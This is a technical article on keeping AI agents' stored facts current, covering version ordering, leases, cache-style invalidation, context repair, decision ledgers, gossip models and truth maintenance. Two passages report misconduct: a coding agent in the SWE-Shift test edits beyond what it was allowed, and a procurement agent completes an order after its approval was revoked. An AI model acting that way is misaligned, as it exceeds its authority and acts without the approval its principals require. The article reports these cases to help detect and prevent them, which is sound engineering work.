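Showing the year worked almost as well as deleting the old versions, and it preserves the history, but the years in this test were reliable. Stored dates also help only if the software uses them. Graphiti marks most superseded facts as invalid, but its default search ignores the marks. Putting valid facts first raised a model's accuracy from 59.3% to 89.3%.

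Telling a model which facts are newer doesn't always stop it from using an old one. In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) gave models four numbered statements and told them that higher numbers were newer. When the statements included the current fact and three unrelated ones, both models tested answered every question correctly. Replacing one unrelated statement with an obsolete version of the current fact cut accuracy to 44.6% for Qwen2.5 7B and 87.8% for Qwen3 14B. In all 50 new errors, the models gave the obsolete value.

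Age may not be the only reason. The "updates" were fictional, so the old value often matched what the models had learned in training. In one case, the old statement correctly named Pierre Beaumarchais as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro*, and the newer one named Thomas Kyd. For an obscure supplier's delivery time, a model would have no value learned in training that conflicts with the update.

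### Does it help to let code pick the newest version?

In *Reliable Post-Retrieval Assembly for Agent Memory*, Reddy and Challaram (2026) tested the obvious remedy on the same kind of numbered facts. They compared three methods, all using GPT-4o mini and the same ten retrieved statements per question. The results support the advice in the paper's original title, *Don't Ask the LLM to Track Freshness*, less strongly than that title suggests.

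| Method | Average accuracy | Accuracy with the longest history |
|---|---|---|
| The model answers directly | 67.2% | 61% |
| The model lists matching facts, then a model picks the newest | 76.0% | 82% |
| The model lists matching facts, then code picks the newest | 78.0% | 82% |

Most of the gain came with the separate listing step, although the direct method was also set to choose words more randomly. Once the model had a clean list, it could usually find the highest number. When the list had at least two candidates, code chose correctly in 95.6% of cases and the model in 89.8%.

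On a second test, with dated chat sessions, the method with code answered 26 of 45 questions correctly and the direct method answered 29, a difference that could easily be due to chance. One failure was on a question about the value before the current one, because the code always returned the latest. Code that picks the newest entry works for "What is the delivery time now?" but not for "What was it when we ordered?"

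### Misjudging elapsed time

Deciding whether a single entry has become too old is harder than picking the newer of two. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* tested this with conversations in which an agent had already looked something up. After a short, medium or long gap, the user asked a question that depended on the result. People judged whether the agent should repeat the lookup, and the comparison used the 3,016 cases where their preference was clear.

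One test measured how well 18 models' decisions about whether to repeat a lookup matched people's preferences. It did not measure whether the fact had actually changed, and the models date from 2025 or earlier. Guessing would score 50%. The best model scored just above 55% without timestamps, and none exceeded 65% with them. Timestamps mostly made models repeat lookups more often, including when people thought it unnecessary. Models also repeated lookups more often in longer conversations, as if they were judging elapsed time by the number of messages.

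Reminding models that time had passed had little effect. Detailed examples of when to look again helped the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini, but few others. Training on such cases greatly improved small open models. Giving models the elapsed time directly made little difference, which makes sense because an agent also needs to know how quickly that kind of fact changes.

### Results for models from 2026

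*Can Agents Keep Up with Time?* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested five recent models on appointments that had passed. In one scenario, a user books a medical check-up for 6 May, returns to the conversation on 5 June and asks how to plan the evening. The agent has a clock tool and the old preparation notes, and it should not tell the user to fast for a check-up tomorrow.

The four models that showed their reasoning called the clock in 105 of 112 such conversations, but 42 of the 92 answers that could be classified still treated the appointment as upcoming. When Su and colleagues pooled these results with tests in which the model received the date automatically, 116 of 346 answers told the user to prepare for the appointment even though the reasoning stated that it had passed.

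They then compared several ways of supplying the information, each time against the same cases with only the clock tool:

| What the model received | Answers treating the appointment as upcoming |
|---|---|
| Today's date in the prompt | 28 of 118, down from 71 |
| The clock's reading, inserted automatically | 32 of 124, down from 73 |
| Both dates and a statement that the appointment had passed | 0 of 123, down from 73 |

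This is the strongest evidence for doing the comparison in code. But when told that the date had passed, models used wording associated with a completed appointment in 102 of 189 answers, although nobody had recorded whether the user attended. The software should therefore add that the outcome is unknown. Models also differed greatly. With the clock tool alone, DeepSeek V4 Flash treated the appointment as upcoming in 20 of 24 answers, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did so in none of 21.

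More capable models still have trouble with old evidence. *SWE-Shift* (Huang, Li et al., 2026) interrupted 17 coding systems during a task and continued from the same point with and without a relevant change. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 67% of the unchanged continuations and 25% of the changed ones. For Claude Fable 5.1, the rates were 62% and 18%. In the scenarios where earlier evidence had gone stale, no system succeeded both with and without the change.

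That zero is partly due to a strict test, which requires a fresh observation even if the resulting code works. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol restored its access to current information, edited the code without checking that information again, and passed all the original tests. It still failed because it made no fresh observation and edited more than it was allowed to. The strict standard makes sense for a delivery date, since an agent that guesses the right date from an old notice is correct only by luck.

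### Choosing what to check first

When an agent can make only a few lookups, it should start with the claims that have the highest expected loss, L × (1 − exp(−rt)). These aren't always the claims that change fastest. A supplier's bank details might change only once in five years, but if a payment to the wrong account costs 2,000, a 200-day-old copy has an expected loss of more than 200. The expected loss for the delivery time, with L = 100, is 54.

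*Plan Pointers and Record-Directive Form in Budgeted Verification of Inherited Agent Memory* (Nakayashiki, 2026) reports that models choosing which memories to check tend to check those that support their current plan. It also describes earlier experiments in which agents that didn't check a withdrawn restriction followed it in about three of four cases. An intact source link doesn't prevent this because, as *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026) points out, the link from a memory to its original record stays correct even after a newer record has withdrawn the content.

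Nakayashiki used a line in the memory store to try to steer which record a model checked. Claude Opus 5 checked the intended record in all 40 runs when the line described which record mattered, and in none of 40 when it gave only the record's identifier. GPT-5.6 models followed both kinds of line. Software that ranks the claims and does the lookups itself doesn't depend on how a model reads such a line.

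### What code can't decide

A recent claim can be outdated if something related to it has changed. *STALE* includes a user who cycles to work every day and later mentions a broken leg. The cycling memory may be only a week old, but it's no longer a good basis for planning a commute. Comparing dates won't detect this, because the injury and the commute are separate facts. Models don't detect it reliably either. The best one tested, in a group that included GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 55.2% overall. Similarly, if the planning agent learns of a fire at the supplier's factory, it should check the delivery time with the supplier again, however recent that information is.

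The work therefore divides fairly naturally:

| Task | Better done by | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Calculating a claim's age | Code | It is a subtraction |
| Comparing the age with the lookup threshold | Code | Models often note the time and then ignore it |
| Picking the newest of several versions | Code, by a small margin | Models do well with a clean list |
| Recognising that two statements concern the same fact | A model | Wording varies |
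| Noticing that an event undermines a claim | A model, with checks | It takes knowledge of the world |
| Setting change rates and error costs | People, from past records | They depend on the business |

The planning agent also needs to see the result in a form that it will act on. Su and colleagues' results suggest stating the conclusion along with the dates:

```
Delivery takes 40 days [c-0412: supplier's notice of 10 Jan 2026,
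69 days old today. Past its limit of 1.8 days. Current value
unknown. Ask the supplier before ordering.]
```

For an expensive order, the software can also block the purchase until the supplier has answered, so a model can't do harm by ordering despite the warning.

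## Notifying agents when a source changes

An agent that judges a claim by its age and change rate is guessing whether the source has changed. If the source's system records which agents hold a copy, it can notify them of changes. Suppose the supplier changes its figure from 40 days to 60 on 12 March. A notice sent that day would reach the planning agent eight days before it orders, if somebody had registered the agent as holding the figure.

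### Polling, invalidation and leases

With polling, an agent asks the source whether its copy is still current, at every use or at fixed intervals. With invalidation, the source keeps a list of holders and notifies each one when the data changes. *Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) proposed a method for file servers that combines a list of holders with a time limit. While a lease runs, the server may not change the data without the holder's approval, and a holder that approves discards its copy. Once the lease expires, the holder must ask the server before using its copy again.

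Yin, Alvisi and colleagues, in *Using Leases to Support Server-Driven Consistency in Large-Scale Systems*, compare these methods by their messages, delays and behaviour during failures. Applied to 50 agents that each use the delivery time once a day, with one change every 90 days, the comparison looks like this:

| Method | Checks between changes | Notices per change | Use of an old figure | If an agent is unreachable |
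|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check at every use | 4,500 | 0 | Never | The agent knows that its check failed |
| Check once a week | About 640 | 0 | For up to a week | The agent knows that its check failed |
| Invalidation | 0 | 50 | Never, if the source waits for every reply | The source may wait forever |
| One-week lease | About 640 | Up to 50 | Never | The source waits for up to a week |

Invalidation needs the fewest messages, but it works poorly when one is lost. A source can go ahead with a change rather than wait indefinitely for an unreachable computer, as the Andrew file system did in the 1980s. That computer could then keep using an old file, because it had no way to distinguish a lost notice from an unchanged file. Andrew limited the damage by having computers check in every ten minutes.

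With leases, a lost message delays the change but doesn't leave anyone using old data, unless a clock is faulty. If the server's clock runs fast or the holder's runs slow, the server may change the data before the lease has expired on the holder's clock.

Even short leases eliminate most checks when a file is read often. If a holder reads a file R times per second and the lease lasts t seconds, one check covers about 1 + Rt reads. Gray and Cheriton measured 0.864 reads per second, so a ten-second lease covers 9.6 reads and cuts checking traffic to about 10%. Facts that agents use once a day need much longer leases to reduce checking, and longer leases mean longer waits when an agent is unreachable.

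Yin and colleagues reduce this problem by requiring a reader to hold two leases, a long one on each item and a short one on everything from the same server. One frequent renewal can then keep a hundred facts usable. They simulated this with about a million page reads from real browser logs and synthetic page changes. Polling every 100,000 seconds (28 hours) gave readers an outdated page about 1% of the time. The two-lease method never did, and it needed only somewhat more messages.

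A company can require leases for its own shared memory, but a supplier won't wait for its customers' agents to approve before changing a delivery time. The closest equivalent is a quotation "valid until 31 March", which commits the supplier to the old terms until then. For most outside sources, the best an agent can get is a notice after the change. Every copy should therefore have an expiry date, to limit the harm if a notice is lost.

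### Processor caches and Token Coherence

Each core of a processor keeps its own copies of data from main memory. Many processors coordinate these copies with a protocol called MESI, named after the four states a copy can be in. *Token Coherence* (Parakhin, 2026) applies the same states to documents that agents share.

| State | In a processor | For agents sharing a parts list |
|---|---|---|
| Modified | The only valid copy, with changes that main memory lacks | One agent has edited the list but not saved it |
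| Exclusive | The only valid copy, identical to main memory | One agent may edit the list |
| Shared | Several cores have valid copies | Several agents may read their copies |
| Invalid | The copy is out of date | The agent must fetch the list before using it |

Suppose the summarising agent and the planning agent both have the list in the Shared state, and the summarising agent wants to enter the new 60-day figure. It asks a central directory for permission to edit. The directory marks the planning agent's copy Invalid and notifies that agent. The summarising agent edits and saves the list, and the directory stores it under a higher version number. The planning agent downloads the new version only when it next needs the list. For most uses, Parakhin recommends a variant in which the directory sends the notice when the editing agent saves, so other agents don't have to react to abandoned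 edits.

Language models are far slower than processors, so a time limit meant for crashed agents can also discard valid edits. By default, the directory releases a document after 30 seconds and discards the edit. In Parakhin's tests, agents lost valid edits this way when model services took more than 20 seconds to respond. The source can also change while a model is still writing its answer, which Khan (2026) calls stale generation in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*. Software can catch this by comparing version numbers again before it carries out the model's action.

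Parakhin also wants to limit how long an agent can work from an old copy if a notice is late. The abstract sets the limit at K reasoning steps, but a later passage sets it at K changes to the document. The two limits can differ greatly. An agent that pauses for two weeks takes no steps but may miss many changes, and an agent's copy of a delivery time may be wrong for months after a single change.

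The printed specification doesn't enforce either limit. Parakhin reports that an automated check of about 2,400 states found no violation with a limit of three. But the printed rules let an agent reread its copy indefinitely, and five reads in a row break the limit as written. A designer who wants the guarantee has to add a rule that forces a new fetch after K steps, preferably with a limit in hours or days as well.

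Parakhin reports token savings of 84% to 95%, but these come from a simulation without any language models. Four simulated agents took 40 steps with three documents of 4,096 tokens each. The baseline sent every document to every agent at every step, even if nothing had changed, and used about 1.98 million tokens. With invalidation, the total was 98,000 tokens when 5% of actions were edits and 312,000 when half were.

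Parakhin found this wasteful baseline in every framework examined, but a fix simpler than invalidation would achieve most of the savings. When 10% of actions were edits, the agents made about 12 edits. Giving every agent a first copy and then sending each edited document to the other three would take roughly 197,000 tokens, compared with 152,000 for invalidation. Invalidation saves about 23% relative to this simpler fix and 92% relative to the baseline.

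The problem is also easier in hardware because a processor can identify two copies of the same data by their address. *Multi-Agent Memory from a Computer Architecture Perspective* (2026) points out that dependencies between agents are usually implicit and that conflicts are often about meaning. For example, "Delivery takes 40 days" and "parts ordered today arrive in mid-May" may contradict each other without sharing an identifier.

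### Repairing what a model has already read

After a copy is marked Invalid, any text that a model has already read from it stays in the model's prompt. In an example from *When Agent Context Goes Stale*, an agent reads in a shop's settings that orders of 100 or more ship free. Someone then lowers the threshold to 50, but when a user asks about an order of 60, the agent still says that shipping isn't free. The paper presents Concord, a program that repairs the prompt.

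When a tool result enters a prompt, Concord registers it with its source, its version and the part of the source that the agent read. It keeps an index from each source to all the prompts that contain text from it. When a source changes, Concord uses the index to find the affected text, ignoring edits to parts the agent never read. It can then refresh the text, add a warning, or leave the text out of future prompts and make the agent read the source again. The tested version updated text in place when the change was small and removed it when the change was larger.

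The test used 40 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require facts from several documents. Before each task, the researchers altered a relevant sentence. They restored the original as soon as the agent had read the altered version, then graded its answer against the restored text.

| Tasks answered correctly, of 40 | Claude Sonnet 5 | GLM 5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 20 | 15 | 24 |
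| Alert that a file has changed | 26 | 23 | 31 |
| Required comparison of old and new text | 36 | 31 | 38 |
| Concord | 40 | 40 | 40 |

Concord also used fewer tokens than the other three methods, and about half as many as the required comparison with Claude Sonnet 5.

An alert that said a source had changed, but not what the change was, helped mostly when the agent read the file again. GLM 5.2 was right in 17 of 18 tasks when it reread a file after the alert, and in 6 of 22 when it didn't. A notice to the planning agent should therefore include the new delivery time, or the software should block the order until the agent has looked it up.

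The perfect scores come from a small test with constructed changes, and a method that succeeds 40 times out of 40 could still have a true failure rate of up to about 9%. The changes also went through a tool that Concord monitored, so Concord could not miss one. The restored sentences were the original ones from Wikipedia, so the models may sometimes have known the right answer from training, though this would have helped every method.

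Concord doesn't repair summaries, plans or decisions based on the old text. In the supplier example, it could correct the notice in the search agent's prompt, but "Delivery takes 40 days" would remain in the summarising agent's message. To correct that message, the system would have to register it as a copy too, which is possible if it has kept the claim's identifier. The software should log the old text before replacing it, so an investigator can see what the agent read.

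### Checking that the correction was used

A corrected record doesn't show that an agent received the correction or acted on it. *Beyond Corrected Memory* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a procurement agent that completes an order after hearing that someone has revoked its approval. The shared memory is correct and the order succeeds, but the agent shouldn't have completed it.

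Researchers tested which details a log needs for an auditor to notice that an agent has violated a duty. They collected 398 pairs of runs in which one run fulfilled a duty and the other violated it. They then removed one kind of detail from the logs of each pair, such as whether the agent had received a message or which record its action relied on. In 328 pairs, this made the two logs identical, so no auditor could have told them apart. Restoring the detail made the logs differ in 321 of those pairs.

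For change notices, this means recording when each agent received the notice and which version of the claim its next action used. Yu and colleagues also describe a gate that checks actions before they take effect. If an order relies on an approval that has since been replaced, the gate blocks the order and identifies the record the agent must reread before retrying. The gate can't undo an order that has already been sent.

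### An update mistaken for a duplicate

A system can send a notice only if it recognises that something has changed. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues, 2026) describes a way that MemClaw, a commercial memory service for groups of agents, can fail to do this. Three of the five authors work for Caura.ai, the company whose service they tested. They say that this is not an independent audit, and they published their logs and several unflattering results.

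MemClaw's duplicate filter rejects new entries that closely resemble an existing one. After the service stores an entry, a contradiction detector searches for an older entry with the same subject and attribute but a different value, and marks the older one outdated. Because the filter runs first, it may reject an update as a duplicate. For example, if the memory contains "The supplier's delivery time is 40 days", the filter may reject "The supplier's delivery time is 60 days", leaving the old figure in place.

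In the live test, agents made 200 pairs of contradictory entries. The filter rejected 206 of the 400 entries. In the 90 pairs where it accepted both, the detector always marked the older entry outdated within about six seconds. The rejection rate is a poor guide to ordinary use because the test's wording was repetitive and many of the rejected entries were exact duplicates. Margalit and colleagues couldn't separate these duplicates from real updates that the filter had wrongly rejected.

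They suggest running the contradiction check first when an entry has a separate subject, attribute and value. The agent that wrote the update can also treat a rejection as a sign that the memory may still hold the old figure. However, the detector checks only attributes that the service expects to have a single value, so in an early version of the test it silently skipped "deployment_region".

### Changes between the decision and the action

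Even a fresh claim can become outdated before anyone acts on it. Suppose the planning agent confirms the 40-day figure with the supplier on 20 March and chooses that supplier, but the order doesn't go out until 30 March. The figure changes once every 90 days on average, so the chance that it still holds on 30 March is exp(−10/90), or 89%.

Merimi, Bakkali and Sakat (2026), in *Fresh at Decision, Stale at Action*, call this limit the freshness ceiling. They give each decision six times: when the source wrote the evidence, when someone last verified it, when the agent decided, the last moment to change the decision, when the action happens, and when the result is known. The age of the evidence at the time of action has two parts:

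age at action = (decision − last verification) + (action − decision)

A new lookup before deciding can reduce only the risk that the figure has already changed. If the planning agent had relied on the 10 January notice alone, the figure would have had a 42% chance of holding on 30 March. Asking again on 20 March raises this to 89%. Only information that arrives after the decision can reduce the remaining risk.

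To deliver that information, Merimi and colleagues propose a decision ledger, a stored list of decisions that an agent can still change. Each entry contains the chosen option, the alternatives, the evidence, the deadline for changes and the time of the action. When the model decides, it also writes three to eight watch conditions, which describe events that would spoil the plan. An entry for the supplier might look like this:

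```
Decision: order from Supplier 12 (alternative: Supplier 7)
Decided: 20 March    Final: 30 March, 09:00
Evidence: c-0412, confirmed 20 March
Watch for: a new delivery time from Supplier 12
           a stoppage at its factory in Gdynia
           a closure of the port of Gdynia
```

Ordinary software compares each news item with the open entries and sends it to the three that match best. At the deadline, the model reads whatever has arrived and keeps or changes its decision. If nothing has arrived, the system doesn't need to call the model.

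The watch conditions matter because important news often doesn't mention the chosen option. In one test case, an assistant picks a restaurant at 13:05 for dinner at 20:30. At 18:40, the grid operator announces a power cut at a substation that supplies the restaurant's district. A search for the restaurant or the district misses the announcement, but a keyword search that includes the watch conditions finds it.

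Merimi and colleagues tested several ways of delivering news, using 128 invented decisions, half of which should change. They also included 96 news items as traps, each about something that appears in a decision's background but doesn't affect it.

| How news reached decisions | Decisive news delivered | Traps delivered | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Qwen3-235B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 0% | 0 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
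| Keyword match with the decision | 62% | 17 | 78.9% | 60.2% | 55.5% |
| The same, with all background facts | 100% | 89 | 93.0% | 61.7% | 54.7% |
| The same, with watch conditions instead | 92% | 20 | 91.4% | 64.1% | 61.7% |
| Everything to every open decision | 100% | 96 | 91.4% | 56.2% | 56.2% |

The last three columns show how many final decisions were correct. The 50% in the first row follows from the design, because a decision that receives no news can't change. The other rows show that sending more news doesn't always help. Merimi and colleagues split accuracy into parts:

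accuracy = (1 − p) × K + p × (d × S + (1 − d) × M)

Here p is the share of decisions that should change, K is the chance that the model keeps a good decision, and d is the chance that decisive news arrives. S is the chance that the model changes a bad decision when it receives that news, and M is the chance that it does so without the news. Suppose half the decisions should change, the model always acts on decisive news and M is zero. If 90% of the decisive news arrives and the model keeps 80% of its good decisions, accuracy is 85%. If all of it arrives but the extra items lead the model to keep only 60% of its good decisions, accuracy falls to 80%.

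The models tested changed their decision in at least 90% of the cases where decisive news arrived. The weaker ones more often abandoned good decisions. Even when they received only news related to the decision, Qwen3-235B and Ministral 8B dropped every plan whose related disruption would end before the activity began, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept them all. In another test, using code to remove disruptions that started after the activity raised Qwen3-235B's score from 85.3% to 92.0%, though with only 75 decisions this could be due to chance.

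Broadcasting every item to every open decision used 3.1 times as many tokens as keyword matching in the first test and 4.0 times as many in the second. In the second test, each decision received an average of 128 items instead of 18. GPT-6.1 Sol got every decision right despite the extra items, but Qwen3-235B's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.7%. Broadcasting is therefore reasonable only for a strong model with few open decisions.

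The news and decisions were synthetic, and the background facts always included the relevant dependency, such as which substation supplied which district. A real ledger can't match news to a dependency nobody recorded. If the planning agent doesn't know that the parts ship through Gdynia, it won't write a watch condition about the port. The ledger also treats every news item as true, so a false report of a factory fire could make the agent drop a good supplier. For an expensive order, the agent should ask the supplier before switching.

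## Correcting a claim after untracked copies have spread

Change notices and leases work only if somebody has a list of the agents that hold a copy. Suppose nobody kept such a list for the supplier's delivery time. Since 5 March, other agents have copied "Delivery takes 40 days" into their notes, plans and emails. On 12 March the supplier changes the time to 60 days, and one agent happens to read the new notice. The others can learn of the change only from one another.

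### Why a fifth of the population never hears

In the 1960s, the mathematicians Daryl Daley and David Kendall modelled how a rumour spreads through a population of three groups. Ignorants haven't heard it, spreaders are passing it on, and stiflers know it but have stopped passing it on. A spreader stops after meeting someone who already knows the rumour, because it no longer seems like news, whereas recovery from a disease doesn't depend on whom the patient meets. When two spreaders meet, both stop. In a simpler version published by Daniel Maki and Maynard Thompson in 1973, only the spreader who made the contact stops.

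Let x be the share of ignorants and y the share of spreaders, and let each spreader contact one random person per unit of time. With probability x the contact is an ignorant, who becomes a spreader. With probability 1 − x the contact already knows, and the spreader stops. In a large population, this gives:

rate of change of x = −xy

rate of change of y = xy − (1 − x)y = (2x − 1)y

The number of spreaders therefore grows until half the population knows, then shrinks. Dividing the second equation by the first removes time:

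dy/dx = −2 + 1/x

At the start almost everyone is ignorant (x = 1, y = 0), so y = 2(1 − x) + ln x. The rumour dies out when y returns to zero, which gives the final-size equation:

x = exp(−2(1 − x))

Its solution below 1 is about 0.203. *Limit theorems for a general stochastic rumour model* (Lebensztayn, Machado and Rodríguez, 2010) proves that the share of people who never hear the rumour approaches this value in both models as the population grows. The paper's formula for the random variation implies that in a group of 100, typically about 20 would never hear it, give or take five or six.

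A correction that spreads this way would leave a fifth of the agents working with the old delivery time. More frequent contact doesn't help, because the correction then spreads faster but also dies out sooner. Telling many agents at the start helps surprisingly little. An equation in *The role of multiple repetitions on the size of a rumor* (Rada, Coletti and colleagues, 2020) implies that telling 10% of agents at the outset still leaves 20.1% of all agents uninformed, and telling half leaves 15%. When more agents already know the correction, spreaders meet one of them sooner and stop.

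### Persistence, and asking instead of telling

Agents reach more of the population if they keep going after a wasted contact. Demers, Gealy and colleagues (1989), in *Epidemic Algorithms for Replicated Database Maintenance*, studied this at Xerox, where several hundred servers held copies of a company directory. If a spreader stops with probability 1/k after each wasted contact, the 2 in the final-size equation becomes k + 1, and the uninformed share falls from 20% at k = 1 to 6% at k = 2. They also simulated 1,000 servers that stopped after a fixed number of wasted contacts:

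| Wasted contacts before stopping | Servers that never hear | Messages per server |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 1.7 |
| 2 | 3.7% | 3.3 |
| 3 | 1.1% | 4.5 |
| 4 | 0.36% | 5.6 |
| 5 | 0.12% | 6.7 |

The share of servers left out is close to exp(−m), where m is the number of messages per server. This is the chance that a given server misses every message when senders choose recipients at random.

News reached more servers when they asked each other for it than when informed servers sent it out. With 4.5 messages per server, asking left 0.06% of servers uninformed, compared with 1.1% for telling. The difference is largest near the end, when few still lack the news. Suppose 10% of agents still lack a correction. If every agent asks one random colleague, an agent stays uninformed only if both it and the colleague lack the correction, so the share falls to 1% after one round and 0.01% after two. If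 each informed agent instead tells one random colleague, many messages go to agents that already know, and the share falls only to about 4% and then 1.6%.

Even a persistent rumour can die out before it reaches every server, so Demers and colleagues recommend a slower process as a backup. At intervals, each server picks another at random, compares the two databases and resolves any differences. If this continues, every update eventually reaches every server or is replaced by a newer one. To save traffic, the servers can compare hashes first and exchange contents only when the hashes differ. Xerox had tried mailing the correct value to every server after each disagreement, but this worked badly. For data held at 300 sites, it could produce 90,000 messages a night.

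### Where agents differ from the models

An agent usually writes to other agents only when its task calls for it, so it may use a correction without ever passing it on. Lebensztayn and colleagues include listeners like this in their rumour model. If half of those who hear the rumour never repeat it, the 2 in the final-size equation becomes 1.5 and 42% of the population never hears it.

Agents also exchange messages along set routes rather than at random. In the supplier example, messages run from the search agent to the summarising agent to the planning agent. The normal workflow sends nothing back, so if the planning agent learns of the 60 days first, the other two may never find out unless a designer adds a return path.

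The agents that need a correction aren't ignorant, either. They already hold the old claim, and one message may not persuade them to give it up. Rada and colleagues model people who start spreading a rumour only after hearing it several times:

| Hearings needed | Never hear | Hear it, but too few times | Total not passing it on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.3% | 0% | 20.3% |
| 2 | 11.7% | 25.1% | 36.7% |
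| 3 | 6.8% | 42.9% | 49.7% |

When people need to hear something two or three times before they are convinced, fewer of them hear nothing, because a spreader keeps going after meeting someone who isn't yet convinced, but more of them end up unconvinced. If agents also needed two or three messages before changing a stored claim, counting the agents that had received a correction would greatly overstate how many had made it.

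The old claim also continues to circulate and can undo a correction. *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026) studied single handoffs in which the receiving agent had enough evidence to answer correctly. A wrong message from the previous agent could still lead it to give the specific wrong answer in that message. An agent that has learned the corrected figure of 60 days might therefore go back to 40 after reading an older summary, unless it has a rule for choosing between the two figures.

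### Keeping the newer version

The simplest such rule is to compare version numbers and keep the copy with the higher one. *Age of Information in Gossip Networks* (Kaswan, Mitra and colleagues, 2023) describes its use in Cassandra, a widely used distributed database. When two machines exchange data, the one with the older version replaces it with the newer one.

*The Age of Gossip in Networks* (Yates, 2021) calculates how far behind the agents in such a network are on average. An agent's lag is the number of versions between its copy and the source's current one. Every agent's lag rises by one when the source changes. An agent's lag drops to zero when it hears from the source, and when it hears from another agent, its lag becomes the lower of the two. Unlike age in days, the lag of an up-to-date agent stays at zero until the source changes.

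Suppose the source produces new versions at rate u and sends its current version to random agents at a total rate of v. Each of n agents also forwards its copy at rate v. If every agent can write to every other, then

average lag ≤ (u/v) × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n)

The sum grows roughly as the logarithm of n. With equal rates (u = v), it is 2.93 for 10 agents and 5.19 for 100.

In a ring, each agent forwards only to its two neighbours, though the source still writes to random agents. Yates found no simple formula for this case, but observed that at equal rates the average lag is close to 1.25 times the square root of n. An exact value comes from considering the best-informed agent in a block of j neighbours, whose average lag is L(j):

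L(n) = 1

L(j) = (1 + L(j + 1)) / (1 + j/n)

For 10 agents, nine steps down from L(10) = 1 give L(1) = 3.33, the lag of a single agent.

| Agents | Fully connected, upper bound | Ring, approximation | Ring, exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.93 versions | 3.95 | 3.33 |
| 100 | 5.19 versions | 12.5 | 11.9 |

The layout hardly matters for 10 agents, but with 100, agents in the ring are more than twice as far behind. Equal rates also mean that each agent sends only one message per change at the source, which is very slow. All the lags shrink by a factor of 90 if the supplier instead changes its terms every 90 days on average, each agent forwards its copy once a day, and one random agent a day checks the supplier's page. With 100 agents, a given agent would then hold an old figure at most about 6% of the time in the connected network and 13% in the ring.

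Corrections work reliably only if every copy of a claim includes its version number. Without one, an agent that holds "Delivery takes 60 days" and receives "Delivery takes 40 days" can't tell whether the message is an old copy or a new change. If it always accepts the latest message, any old copy still in circulation can reverse the correction, and if it never replaces a claim, it can't accept a correction at all. Most suppliers don't number their notices, so agents have to use the source date as the version number. They can't use the relay date, because it makes an old copy look new.

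### Why deleting a claim doesn't get rid of it

Sometimes there is no newer value, as when a supplier withdraws its delivery time without announcing another. If an agent deletes the claim, its next exchange with an agent that still has it will put it back, which Demers and colleagues call resurrection. The deleted entry looks like one that was never filled in, so the agent treats the old copy as new information.

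Language models can bring back a deleted detail even without such an exchange. *When Generated Information Returns* (2026) had models write articles partly from earlier model-written ones. After the researchers removed a false venue from the earlier articles without noting there that it was wrong, it reappeared in a new one. In an example from *KEEPER* (2026), an agent's memory placed it in a bathroom when it was in a kitchen. One update corrected the location, but a later one made it wrong again, although the agent was still in the kitchen.

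The remedy at Xerox was to replace a deleted item with a death certificate, a dated statement that the item no longer holds. It spreads like any other data, and a server that has both the certificate and an older copy of the item removes the copy. One for the delivery time might look like this:

```
Withdrawn: c-0412, "delivery time is 40 calendar days"
Source date of the withdrawn claim: 10 January 2026
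Withdrawn on: 12 March 2026
Last activated: 12 March 2026
```

Certificates take up space, but a server that discards them after 30 days has no protection against old data that turns up later. Demers and colleagues therefore have most servers discard a certificate after a set period, while a few randomly chosen servers keep a dormant copy. If the old data reaches one of those servers, the certificate becomes active and spreads again. They estimate that this could extend the protection from 30 days to several years without using more space. If half of all servers fail permanently, the chance of losing every dormant copy is 1 in 16 with four copies and about 1 in 1,000 with ten.

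The separate activation date prevents a reactivated certificate from cancelling newer, valid claims. Suppose the supplier returns to 40 days on 1 May, and on 10 June an old copy of the January claim reactivates a dormant certificate. If the certificate's withdrawal date changed to 10 June, it would also cancel the valid claim of 1 May. The withdrawal date therefore stays at 12 March, and only the activation date changes.

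A database can match a certificate to an item by name, but an agent can do so only if the claim still has its identifier. A note such as "allow about six weeks for parts" has no identifier, so a model would have to recognise that it states the withdrawn claim, and would sometimes fail to. Agents may also keep notes, backups and old conversations for years, so certificates need to last as long as an agent might reread any of that text.

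### Withdrawing what followed from the claim

A certificate removes the delivery time but not the conclusions agents drew from that time. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) reviews 435 works on agents with lasting memory and finds that research concentrates more on storing and retrieving information than on governing or removing it. The paper warns that a deleted record can survive in material derived from it.

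Jon Doyle, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, addressed this problem in 1979 with what he called a truth maintenance system. Whenever a program draws a conclusion, it gives the system a justification listing the claims that the conclusion depends on. A justification can also list claims that must not hold, so "delivery takes 40 days" can depend on the January notice as long as no later notice exists. The system labels a claim "in" if at least one of its justifications is fully satisfied, and "out" otherwise.

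Suppose the planning agent learns of the March notice on 25 March, five days after placing its order:

| Claim | Recorded justifications | After the news |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery takes 40 days | The January notice, if no later notice exists | Out |
| The parts arrive on 29 April | The 40-day delivery time and the order date | Out |
| Assembly can start on 30 April | The arrival on 29 April | Out |
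| The parts arrive before 1 June | (a) The arrival on 29 April; (b) the supplier's contractual guarantee of 25 May | In, because of (b) |
| The supplier is on the approved list | The list itself | In |

The system goes through these claims in order of dependence, so the planning agent doesn't have to remember what it concluded from the delivery time. It can then add the 60-day figure and derive a new arrival date of 19 May. The withdrawn claims stay in the store, labelled "out", so the system can restore them without deriving them again if the March notice turns out to be a mistake.

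Doyle's system also rejects circular support, which agents can easily create. If a summary cites a plan for the 40-day figure and the plan cites the summary, each still appears justified after the January notice is gone. The system first treats every affected claim as undecided, then accepts only those it can trace to support outside the circle.

Doyle's programs could identify the claims they had used, but a language model may list the wrong ones in its justification. If the justification omits the delivery time, correcting that time will not cause the conclusion to be withdrawn. Listing the whole prompt is safer but leads to frequent withdrawals. An answer that lists 20 independent claims, each of which changes every 90 days on average, would have to be withdrawn about every four and a half days.

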